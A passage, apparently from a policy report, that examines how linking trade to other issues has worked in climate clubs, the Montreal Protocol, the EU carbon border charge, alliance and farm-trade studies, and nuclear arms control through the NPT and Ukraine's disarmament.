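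A club could also use existing trade agreements. Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2025), in *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, found that the countries that benefit most from such agreements also produce more trade-related emissions. Making their market access depend on carbon pricing would therefore put the most pressure on countries whose participation matters. It would also put valuable agreements at risk if those countries refused.

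### When a compulsory link backfires

Requiring countries to join both a trade agreement and an environmental agreement, or neither, can make cooperation less stable. Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, call this requirement a tie-in and distinguish it from voluntary linkage. They studied three identical countries that trade with one another and suffer from one another's pollution. Any country can object to a proposed agreement, and the others can respond by rearranging their own agreements.

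The table shows two of their examples, with payoffs multiplied by 1,000. In the first, the countries import a large share of the goods they consume. In the second, they import much less. Where two numbers appear, the first is for the country that breaks away and the second is for each of the other two.

| Outcome | High trade | Low trade |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperate on trade and pollution | 722 | 907 |
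| One leaves the pollution agreement but keeps free trade | 742, 697 | 936, 867 |
| One leaves both agreements | 642, 695 | 923, 866 |
| One leaves both, and the others cooperate only on trade | 607, 692 | 859, 868 |
| All cooperate only on trade | 696 | 870 |
| No cooperation | 656 | 863 |

In the high-trade example, the tie-in keeps countries in the pollution agreement. Without it, a country can leave that agreement, keep free trade and get 742 instead of 722. The other two countries then get 697 each, and would get less if they punished the country that left by ending their own pollution agreement or excluding it from trade. With the tie-in, a country that leaves the pollution agreement must also leave the trade agreement, and gets only 642.

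In the low-trade example, the tie-in does harm. A country that leaves both agreements gets 923, more than the 907 it gets from full cooperation. Without the tie-in, the other two would end their pollution agreement but keep trading freely with each other. This would raise their payoffs from 866 to 868 and cut the payoff of the country that left to 859, so no country would leave. The tie-in prevents this response because the two can keep free trade only if they also keep their pollution agreement. Ending both would give them only 863, so they keep both, and the country that left still gets 923.

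Conconi and Perroni concluded that a tie-in is more likely to help with small environmental problems than with large ones such as climate change. But their calculations give limited reason to fear that a tie-in would do harm. It affected the stability of full cooperation in 37% of the 190 combinations of assumptions they tested, and it helped in nine out of ten of those. Nobody knows which combinations best resemble real negotiations, so these figures are not probabilities. The example in which the tie-in does harm also depends on small differences in payoffs, and under a different assumption about how the countries bargain, the tie-in has no effect in either example.

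The mechanism still matters for the design of a club, because members may need to drop one form of cooperation to protect another, and an automatic rule can stop them. Conconi's alternative is a system of "open rules", under which states may link agreements but do not have to. A treaty could similarly let its members decide when to restrict trade with outsiders.

### How the ozone treaty gained every country

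*Trade Effects of Environmental Agreements* notes that researchers often treat environmental clubs as a theory without real examples. The Montreal Protocol comes closest to being one. Governments adopted it in 1987 to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. These included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Every country in the United Nations had ratified the protocol by 2009.

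The Montreal Protocol restricts trade between members and non-members in the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls, and its members later extended the restrictions to products that contain them. Non-members that can show they follow its rules are exempt. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. It met that condition in time to enter into force in January 1989.

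The effect of the trade ban depends on who has already joined. Suppose a country imports all its CFCs. While most producers are outside the treaty, it can stay out and keep buying. Once they join, it loses its suppliers and can no longer sell refrigerators containing CFCs to member states. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore regard the protocol as a tipping game, with an entry threshold that helped countries coordinate. The threshold counted consumption as well as states, so a large number of small countries could not bring the treaty into force alone.

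The ban put less pressure on large developing countries that could make the chemicals for their own markets, notably China and India. In 1990, the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the additional costs that developing countries face in giving up the chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries with low consumption also had ten extra years to comply.

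A payment and a penalty together can persuade a country to join when neither would be enough alone. If giving up CFCs costs a country 3 and the trade ban costs it 2 if it stays out, the ban alone won't make it join, and neither will a payment of 2. With both, joining leaves it 1 better off than staying out. The ban also reduces the payment the other members need to offer from more than 3 to more than 1.

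The economist Ulrich Wagner used the dates on which countries ratified the protocol to estimate how they influenced one another. Barrett and Dannenberg report his finding that, because of the trade restriction, early ratification by some countries caused others to ratify. With ordinary free riding, by contrast, each additional member makes staying out more attractive. But other influences could produce the same pattern Wagner found. For example, each new member enlarges the market for CFC substitutes, which can lower their price for later members.

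A rival explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that CFCs were cheap to replace. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that controlling them would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country took part. On those figures, the United States had no reason to free ride. The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could also expect to sell the substitutes.

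Cheap substitutes and the trade ban could both help explain why countries joined. Lower costs reduce α − β and therefore the tipping point. In the low-gain setting of the experiment, reducing the free-riding gain from 3 to 1 would lower the tipping point from 3.5 other members to 2.5. Low costs probably explain why the United States led, while the ban and the fund better explain why countries with less to gain followed. The ban's contribution is hard to measure because members would have little need to use the threat whether it had persuaded almost everyone to join or had never been necessary.

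Rules on oil tankers spread in a similar way. Under MARPOL, the international agreement on pollution from ships, coastal states could bar tankers that did not meet a new technical standard from their ports. As more ports applied the standard, these tankers had fewer places to go. Barring them also protected the port state's own coast, so the threat was more credible than the threat of a general tariff would have been.

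### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism resembles a climate club but applies much less pressure. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023, importers had to report the emissions from producing these goods, and the charge applies to goods imported from January 2026. Its rate follows the price of EU emission permits, and importers can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad.

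Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of steel, emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, and sells 10 tonnes to the EU. If the full charge is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, importers owe €1,600. This gives the country's government a reason to impose the same carbon price at home, since it could then collect that money itself. But the charge does not apply to the other 90 tonnes of steel, or to the country's power stations and cars. Producers can also send their cleanest steel to the EU and sell the rest elsewhere. A climate club would instead tax all the country's exports to members until the country adopted a carbon price across its economy.

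Other countries have expanded carbon pricing since the EU announced the charge. In 2025, China extended its national emissions trading system to steel, cement and aluminium, and Turkey passed a climate law that provides for emissions trading. China's choice of industries and Turkey's dependence on the European market suggest that the charge had some influence. But China had planned to add these industries before the EU adopted the charge, so the charge may have affected the timing more than the decision.

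The charge has also met resistance. Russia challenged it at the WTO in May 2025. In August 2025, as part of a wider trade deal with the United States, the EU promised to work on more flexibility in how it applies the charge. The American case shows the weakness of assuming that other states won't retaliate. The United States could use its influence over the rest of the trading relationship instead of responding with a matching carbon tax.

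Most of the pressure from the charge is still to come. Under rules the EU adopted in 2025, importers cannot buy certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027. The EU is also phasing in the charge until 2034, as it withdraws free emission permits from its own producers. Reactions up to late 2026 are therefore responses to a cost that exporters expect and governments still have time to negotiate down.

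## What do statistical studies of many agreements show?

Statistical studies compare many linked and unlinked negotiations. This gives better evidence of what linking issues changes than a single case, such as the EU's carbon border charge, which cannot show what governments would have done without the link. Researchers have studied military alliances, farm trade, human rights and the environment this way, but not engineered pandemics or uncontrolled AI. Some studies measured whether states reached an agreement, some whether they kept it, and a few whether the underlying harm fell.

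### Do linked negotiations succeed more often?

*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast, 2012) examines European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Existing data covered only signed alliances, so nobody could tell whether an offer on another issue made states more likely to sign. Poast searched diplomatic histories for negotiations that had failed. In 1816, for example, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain asked Spain to open the colonies to trade in return, and Spain refused.

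The full data cover 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 127 failed. Negotiators offered trade cooperation in only 12 of the 308 and foreign aid in another eight. Poast counted each negotiation once, however many states took part. Many studies instead split agreements into pairs of states, which would treat a 28-member NATO as 378 separate alliances. One of these would be an alliance between Belgium and Turkey, which makes little sense without the United States.

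Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, reports that an economic offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points in negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Poast used matching, which compares each negotiation that included an offer with similar ones that did not. Similarity was judged on features such as the size of the states' armed forces, whether they shared borders and whether war was near.

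Historians may have missed some offers, especially in failed negotiations. Suppose the records show ten offers, eight of them successful, and 100 negotiations without an offer, 50 of them successful. Offers then seem to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%. But if five of the 50 failures also included an offer that nobody recorded, the success rate is about 53% with or without an offer. Allowing for offers missing from the record, Poast found that the effect was at most 23 percentage points, so it could be much smaller.

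For 1815 to 1859, the same method suggests that trade offers reduced the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points. One explanation is that European governments did not yet value trade concessions. Britain and France signed the first major free trade agreement between European powers, the Cobden–Chevalier treaty, in 1860. Before then, many people outside Britain suspected that free trade mainly served British interests. This explanation would fit the theory, since a concession helps only if the other side wants it. But both estimates rest on very few offers. With ten offers, one different outcome changes the success rate by 10 points.

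Research on farm trade has a larger sample. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), an earlier version of the 2004 study, analysed 153 American negotiations with Japan and 114 with the EU between 1970 and 1999. Each case was one product, or group of products, in one negotiation. Davis scored linkage from 0, for talks on farming alone, to 3, for a package that tied farming to industry. The Uruguay Round scored 3 because countries had to accept or reject its agreements as a whole. The Tokyo Round of the 1970s scored 2 because countries could choose among ten agreements.

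The table shows how much each kind of pressure changed the estimated chance of major liberalisation, in percentage points, with other factors such as economic growth held constant.

| Source of pressure | Japan | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Strong link between farming and industry | +70 | +41 |
| Ruling that the policy broke trade law | +66 | No clear effect |
| Formal complaint settled before a ruling | No clear effect | +24 |
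| Threat of retaliation, at its highest level | +38 | No clear effect |

Strong linkage is the only one of the four with a clear effect in both places. The figure for threats against Japan is an extrapolation, because the highest threat level means actual sanctions, which the United States never imposed on Japan in these disputes.

The success of threats also depended more on Japanese politics. When the United States made a specific threat, the estimated chance of major liberalisation was 15% if Japan's governing party held 40% of lower-house seats, and 74% if it held 60%. Davis found no such dependence for linkage, probably because a package gives a government allies at home. In December 1991 the head of GATT, the forerunner of the World Trade Organisation, proposed a single agreement covering every sector. Japan's export association endorsed it at once and urged the government to be more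 flexible on farming. Japan ended its ban on rice imports two years later. In 1998, when Asian and Pacific countries negotiated under voluntary rules, Japanese business stayed largely silent and the government refused to make concessions on fish.

These estimates are less certain than the number of cases suggests. About 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones come from the Uruguay Round, so anything else unusual about that round could be mistaken for an effect of linkage. Davis also measured what governments agreed to, not how much trade grew. Replacing an import quota with a tariff counted as major liberalisation, although a high enough tariff can keep out just as many goods.

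### Why the choice to link distorts the evidence

Negotiators decide when to link issues, and the reasons for their decision may also affect whether the negotiations succeed. Suppose half of all negotiations are easy and succeed 80% of the time without linkage, while the other half are hard and succeed 20% of the time without it. Suppose also that linkage raises the success rate by 10 percentage points in both groups.

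| When negotiators use linkage | Success with linkage | Success without linkage | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in hard cases | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Only in easy cases | 90% | 20% | +70 points |

A government may add trade to an alliance negotiation because the talks are failing, or because the two sides are already close and want a broader partnership. Matching removes the resulting bias only if it accounts for whatever made the negotiations easy or hard. Historians can't easily measure how badly each government wanted an alliance, though they can count soldiers and check borders.

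*Causal Inference without Ignorability* (Mebane and Poast 2013) examines what researchers can conclude when they don't know why some cases received a treatment, or even which cases did. Each negotiation either included an offer or didn't, so researchers can't observe how it would have ended otherwise. The method the paper builds on fills in each missing result with the best and worst possibilities, which gives a range for the average effect.

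The alliance data show how wide that range can be. If all 20 economic offers had led to agreement (in fact, some failed), the average effect of an offer could be anywhere from −52 to +48 percentage points. It would be −52 if the other 161 agreements would all have collapsed with an offer, and +48 if all 127 failures would have succeeded with an offer and the 20 linked agreements would have failed without one. With a yes-or-no outcome and complete records of who made offers, such a range is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

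Researchers therefore need assumptions even to learn whether linkage helps or hurts. They might assume, for example, that an offer on another issue never makes agreement less likely, but that's questionable here. The political scientist James Morrow argued that such an offer can look like weakness, which could lead the other side to hold out for more.

Davis's study is partly protected against this problem. The Uruguay Round covered more than 100 countries and many products, so the United States did not choose separately whether to link each Japanese or European product to industry. Davis also included negotiations that ended with no change, and controlled for threats, budgets and domestic politics. But governments may have agreed to such a broad agenda because they were already more willing to reform. The link also became credible partly through events during the round, such as a walkout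 by Latin American countries in 1990, as well as through its original rules. The published version adds case studies of why countries chose to link issues, which can test these explanations more directly than further control variables.

### Do states keep linked promises?

Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, tested compliance with alliances using buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought, as Poland did in the 1920s and 1930s. Allies are often reluctant to stand by a buffer state because it is likely to be invaded. Poast compared buffer states whose alliances had trade provisions with buffer states that had alliances without such provisions or no alliance at all. Those with trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations and fewer attacks by third parties, and their allies broke their promises less often.

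The result matters because it covers the harm itself as well as compliance. But a great power may offer trade to the buffer state it already most wants to defend. It is also unclear whether the trade provisions gave allies something to lose by deserting, or deterred attackers by showing that the ally had a stake in the country.

Selection also affects compliance rates in general. Earlier research found that states failed to meet their alliance obligations only about 25% of the time. Since 41% of the negotiations in Poast's data ended without an alliance, governments may be signing mainly promises that they and their partners expect to keep. Compliance can then be high because states choose agreements carefully, even if the agreements do little to change their behavior.

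Human-rights conditions in trade agreements are closer to enforcement linkage. In a 2005 study of 177 states from 1972 to 2002, Emilie Hafner-Burton compared how political repression responded to hard standards, which tie trade benefits to respect for human rights, and soft standards, which do not. She found that hard standards often led to less repression, while soft standards and ordinary human-rights treaties had no consistent effect. This suggests that the threat of losing trade benefits matters more than a promise to respect human rights.

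Governments that plan to reduce repression may be more willing to sign agreements with hard standards. Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt re-examined the question in 2013, using matching to account for which states join, and found that the apparent benefit of hard standards largely disappeared. The human-rights result is therefore weak evidence that a trade penalty can change the behaviour of a government that doesn't already intend to reform.

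Trade agreements now often include promises on other issues, but many of these promises are not legally enforceable. Conconi describes a dataset of 279 agreements, more than a third of which contain legally enforceable provisions on matters outside the WTO's mandate. A comparison of 14 EU agreements with 14 American ones found almost four times as many provisions on such matters in the EU agreements, but many of those were unenforceable. A study that only counts clauses would therefore overstate the amount of linkage.

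Some of the better evidence on harm comes from a study of forests by Ryan Abman, Clark Lundberg and Michele Ruta. They used satellite data to compare forest loss after trade agreements with and without provisions to protect forests or biodiversity. Agreements without these provisions led to more deforestation, and including the provisions entirely offset that increase. The researchers tried to account for governments choosing which agreements include such provisions, and the satellite data meant they didn't have to rely on governments to report their own compliance. But the provisions mainly prevented damage that the trade agreements would have caused, which is a more modest achievement than using trade to reduce an existing danger.

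### Do the expected supporters back the link?

In theory, an environmental clause in a trade agreement widens the win-set by gaining the support of environmental groups. Lee's *Organizing for Issue Linkage* tests this with the positions of 32 American environmental groups on ten trade agreements between 2002 and 2023. Each of its 2,336 observations records one group's position on one agreement in one year.

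Environmental groups were divided, even over the same agreement. The United States promised to include seven international environmental agreements in its trade deal with Peru and in later deals, and its trade agreements let governments enforce environmental rules through the same procedures as commercial rules. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth still declined to endorse the Peru deal. Lee found that groups with more ties to intergovernmental environmental organisations were more likely to support linkage, even after controlling for the groups' revenue, campaign donations and access to government, and for how enforceable the agreements were.

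Lee argues that this is because these ties help groups detect violations and press governments to act. For example, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a conservation group that supported linkage, used export permits issued under the international convention on trade in endangered species. It compared where Peruvian exporters said they had cut their timber with the Peruvian government's field reports. The two did not match, which gave the group evidence of illegal logging that it could use to demand enforcement of the trade agreement. A group without access to the permits, or without experience with the convention, would have struggled to do the same.

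The link may also not be causal, since groups that are comfortable working with governments may both join international bodies and support trade deals. Lee partly addresses this by controlling for membership of an official committee that advises American trade negotiators. The measure of support is also broad, because it includes groups that made demands the government could meet without derailing the talks, even if they never endorsed the agreement.

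A negotiator who assumes every environmental group will support an environmental clause may therefore overestimate the win-set. The same could happen with a trade agreement that promises laboratory inspections. Public-health groups might oppose it if they doubt anyone will act on the inspectors' findings, and exporters in the other country might oppose it because they fear the consequences of those findings.

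### How far the results carry over to catastrophic risks

Poast argued that if linkage makes alliances with vulnerable buffer states more credible, it should help in nearly any context. Alliances, like agreements on catastrophic risks, involve high stakes. But an alliance can protect its members without protecting anyone else, so the alliance data provide little evidence about free riding on a global public good. Wagner's estimates for the Montreal Protocol and the Barrett and Dannenberg experiment are more relevant to that problem.

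Human-rights conditions also resemble safety rules in that both concern what a government does or allows within its own borders. A trading partner can withdraw benefits after an abuse and restore them when the government reforms, but it cannot undo the release of an engineered virus, or a breakout that leaves the partner too weak to retaliate. The evidence on compliance therefore applies best to duties that come well before a disaster, such as admitting inspectors or reporting accidents, where others can detect a breach and respond in time.

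Davis's results support making a package credible and giving domestic industries a reason to want it. They don't show that industry would overcome opposition from a military establishment as it sometimes overcame opposition from farmers. Japan could compensate its farmers with money, but a government that believes it needs a weapon to survive may not accept any compensation for giving it up.

Researchers also lack a large sample of catastrophes for measuring the effect on harm. Suppose an agreement might cut the annual chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, or might do nothing. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is 90% if the agreement works and 82% if it does not. Someone who was 50% confident at the start that it works should therefore be only 53% confident after 20 years without a disaster. Comparing many countries would not help much, because a global disaster would affect linked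 and unlinked countries alike.

Governments can instead measure intermediate results, such as the number of laboratories inspected or the time taken to report an accident. These measures provide evidence sooner, but only if they reflect the danger. In Peru, the timber had export permits, and the violations were discovered only when someone checked where the trees had supposedly been cut.

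## What did linkage do in nuclear arms control?

Governments have struck too few bargains over nuclear weapons for statistical studies, but historians can trace what each side offered or threatened and whether it followed through. It is harder to establish what would have happened without linkage. Linkage worked differently in each of four cases: American dealings with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Ukraine's surrender of its Soviet warheads, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

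### Arms talks and Soviet conduct elsewhere

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, he wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, and Moscow wanted talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons. In a letter that February, published in *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*, Nixon argued that the great issues were interrelated, so cooperation on one could not last alongside confrontation on another. He rejected "artificial linkages" between particular points of negotiation. In Haas's terms, Nixon was describing substantive linkage. In practice the administration used tactical linkage, delaying the arms talks in the hope of concessions on Vietnam and the Middle East.

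The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on Nixon's first meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, quotes an American diplomat who found the Soviets intrigued by the prospect of negotiations but "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage". But the United States wanted the arms talks too, so carrying out the threat to delay them would also have hurt American interests. By early May an American envoy had told Dobrynin that Washington hoped to discuss a date and place soon. The talks opened in November 1969 without any Soviet help on Vietnam.

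The link faced a harder test in the spring of 1972, when North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union had armed, invaded the South. Nixon responded by bombing the North and mining its harbours shortly before a planned summit in Moscow. His adviser Henry Kissinger later wrote, in the *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, that these actions endangered everything their secret channel to Dobrynin had been set up to achieve. The Soviet Union still went ahead with the summit, and the two sides signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, together known as SALT I.

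Kissinger saw this as linkage working, because Soviet leaders had too much at stake to cancel. But Moscow kept arming North Vietnam, so it may have treated the two issues as separate. The opening to China is another possible explanation. Nixon had visited Beijing three months earlier, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear being left out. The U.S. State Department lists both linkage and "triangular diplomacy", which used relations with China to put pressure on Moscow, among Nixon's methods.

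A narrower link over Berlin worked better. West Germany had signed a treaty with Moscow in 1970 accepting the postwar borders, but it refused to ratify it until the Soviet Union agreed to secure access to West Berlin. Moscow replied that the Berlin agreement would take effect only once West Germany had ratified the treaty. Both came into force on 3 June 1972. Each side could withhold its part without losing much, and neither had to go first. The West German government barely had a majority in parliament, so it would probably have failed to ratify the treaty without the Berlin agreement.

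### Trade in return for emigration

Nixon also used trade as an incentive. In October 1972, the two governments agreed that Soviet goods would receive the same tariffs as those of most other countries, subject to Congress's approval. Nixon and Kissinger hoped that trade would give Moscow a reason to behave cautiously abroad. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik wanted freer emigration in return, because the Soviet Union had just imposed a heavy tax on educated emigrants, most of them Jews. Jackson and Vanik's amendment denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

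The threat had some early success, since Moscow stopped collecting the tax in 1973. But after Jackson announced that 60,000 people a year would be allowed to leave, the Soviet government denied making any such promise. Congress passed the amendment in December 1974, along with a separate law that limited credits to $300 million over four years. Moscow cancelled the trade agreement the next month.

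| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union (approximate) | Relations with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 35,000 | Congress is considering the trade agreement |
| 1975 | 13,000 | Moscow has cancelled the agreement |
| 1979 | 51,000 | A new arms treaty awaits a Senate vote |
| 1984 | 900 | Détente has ended |
| 1989 | 71,000 | Mikhail Gorbachev is reforming the Soviet system |

Moscow seems to have let more people leave when it hoped for a valuable agreement and fewer when it had little to hope for. This explanation fits the emigration figures better than either side's account of the amendment. Kissinger argued that quiet diplomacy had been raising emigration until the amendment ruined it, and the amendment's supporters replied that it gave Moscow a lasting reason to let people go. Emigration did fall after 1973, as Kissinger's argument predicts, but it peaked in 1979 with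 the amendment in force, and then collapsed although the amendment had not changed. The limit on credits may also have mattered more than the amendment, because the Soviet Union wanted loans more than lower tariffs.

Nixon had also planned to offer trade in return for restraint in Africa or the Middle East, but the president could no longer do so once Congress had made trade depend on emigration. Russia allowed free emigration after the Soviet collapse, but Congress did not exempt it from the amendment until December 2012. Before then, Russia had normal tariffs only because presidents repeatedly granted them.

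### Afghanistan and SALT II

Under President Jimmy Carter, American officials disagreed openly about linkage. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa to have consequences for arms control. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wanted to keep the issues apart because limits on Soviet missiles were useful to the United States whatever the Soviets did in Africa. In June 1979, Carter signed SALT II, which set equal limits on the two sides' missile launchers and bombers. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never held one.

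The treaty might have failed anyway. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had backed it by only nine votes to six, short of the two-thirds majority it would need in the full Senate. The invasion may have given Carter a reason to postpone a vote he was likely to lose.

Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat who had worked on SALT I, argued in *Détente and Confrontation* that by late 1979 Soviet leaders thought they had little left to lose, because SALT II was stuck in the Senate, hopes for trade had faded, and NATO had just decided to place new missiles in Europe. Kissinger blamed Congress for taking away both the rewards for Soviet restraint and the means of resisting Soviet expansion, notably by ending covert aid in Angola. The two men disagreed about who was to blame for détente's decline, but both accounts imply that linkage had become too weak to deter the invasion of Afghanistan or, in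 the terms of the repeated game, that no slack enforcement power remained.

Shelving the treaty was also a milder punishment than it seemed. Each government said it would respect the SALT II limits as long as the other did, and the United States did not deliberately exceed them until November 1986. Carter also stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union, which hurt American farmers. The Soviets bought grain elsewhere, and President Ronald Reagan, who had promised farmers he would end the embargo, did so in April 1981 while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Arms limits survived mainly because both sides valued them for their own sake, which was Vance's argument for keeping them separate from other disputes.

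### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is a much larger bargain. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they can share in civilian nuclear technology, and all members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

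The promise not to build nuclear weapons is easier to enforce than the promise to disarm. Inspectors can check whether a country is diverting uranium, and suppliers can stop selling it fuel if it is. But the treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and no penalty for failing to disarm.

Suppliers later moved the bargain closer to participation linkage. India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, and the main exporting countries responded by coordinating their export rules. In 1992, they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities, with an exception for the recognised nuclear powers. In 2008, they weakened the penalty for staying outside the treaty by exempting India, which gained access to civilian nuclear trade without joining or giving up its weapons.

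Civilian nuclear help is a risky reward because it can make a weapons programme easier. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that civilian programmes rarely lead to weapons, partly because they make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Both effects are possible. A power station that depends on imported fuel gives suppliers leverage over the country that owns it, whereas a uranium enrichment plant reduces that leverage and brings the country closer to a bomb.

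The treaty's effect is hard to separate from other reasons for restraint. In the 1960s, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, and nine have them now. But Japan and West Germany also had American protection, and many other members had no serious interest in a bomb. A 2016 study by Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for such differences and found that joining the treaty did make countries less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

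Scholars also disagree about whether the treaty is a bargain. The usual account describes an exchange between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that it was closer to collusion, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set aside their rivalry to keep others from getting nuclear weapons and pressed their allies to join. The treaty's text supports the first account, but the second better explains why so many countries accepted a disarmament promise with no deadline. An ally that feared losing American protection if it stayed out could care more about keeping that protection than about the treaty's rewards.

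### A permanent promise for a provisional one

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. This gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage, because they could refuse a permanent extension if they were unhappy with progress on disarmament. In May 1995, they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for a stronger review process, a list of disarmament goals that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

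The nuclear powers could probably have got the extension without this package. More than 100 of the treaty's roughly 180 members had already co-sponsored a proposal for indefinite extension, and a majority was enough. But the package allowed the conference to adopt the extension without a vote, which helped to keep dissatisfied countries committed to the treaty.

The extension took effect at once, but its supporters could not enforce the rest of the deal. Governments completed the test ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. Talks on banning the production of material for weapons have made no progress, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. Members can still leave the NPT with three months' notice, but threatening to leave gives little leverage to a country that does not want nuclear weapons and would lose the protection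 of its neighbours' promises.

Whether the nuclear powers have kept their disarmament pledge depends on what the pledge requires. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. American officials have cited such cuts and argued that the NPT requires negotiations in good faith, not disarmament by a certain date. In 1996, the International Court of Justice interpreted the obligation more strictly, saying that states must also bring those negotiations to a conclusion. Critics add that the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces expired in February 2026. The end of the Cold War explains the cuts better than the NPT does, since the NPT had been in force for more than 15 years before they began.

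In 2017, 122 non-nuclear states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. No nuclear power has joined, so the treaty offers nothing that could be exchanged for disarmament.

The 2026 NPT review conference ended in May with no agreed document, the third such failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), one important obstacle was a statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats reported that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which had been under IAEA inspection. In an interview published by Chernenko, *«Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия»* (2026), Russia's chief delegate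 also pointed to Israeli and American actions.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, because the 2015 and 2022 meetings also each deadlocked over a single one. Under a consensus rule, a quarrel between two members can block agreement on everything else. But removing Iran from the agenda might not have produced agreement. The conference president reported difficulties with more than one section of the draft, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and civilian technology. The treaty remains in force whether or not a conference agrees on a final document.

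### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. Russia kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine promised in 1992 to give up the weapons, but the next year its parliament made this conditional on compensation and security guarantees.

In January 1994, Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for dismantling, and Russia would return part of their value as fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. The United States would advance Russia $60 million for the fuel and give Ukraine at least $175 million to help dismantle its missiles and silos. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to hand over at least 200 warheads while Russia supplied fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The exchange needed all three countries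 because Ukraine had the warheads, Russia could make the fuel, and the United States had the money.

That December, Ukraine joined the NPT. On the same day, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which they promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators called these promises "assurances" rather than "guarantees" because the United States was not promising to defend Ukraine as it would a NATO ally. If an attack involved nuclear weapons, the signatories would seek action from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

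The practical exchange worked. Ukraine received fuel and aid, and the last warheads left the country in 1996. But Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Russia argued that the 2014 change of government in Kyiv had altered its obligations, and that the memorandum had only ruled out nuclear attack. The second claim contradicts the text, which rules out any use of force except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows. The United States and Britain, the other two signatories, imposed sanctions and later sent weapons, but the memorandum did not require either.

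The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons because they were the only reliable way to deter Russia. Steven Miller replied in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* that keeping them would be dangerous and might provoke the conflict they were meant to prevent. Mariana Budjeryn's later history, *Inheriting the Bomb*, stresses that Ukraine did not have a working deterrent to give up. To get one, it would have needed to gain control of the weapons and build an industry to maintain them, while its economy was collapsing and it needed Western support.

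The invasions show that Mearsheimer was right to doubt the assurances, but not that Ukraine could have kept a usable arsenal. Without the 1994 exchange, Ukraine would probably have faced isolation and heavy pressure from Washington and Moscow, and might still have given up the warheads, on worse terms. Its parliament dropped most of its conditions within weeks of the agreement, which suggests that the package at least affected the timing.

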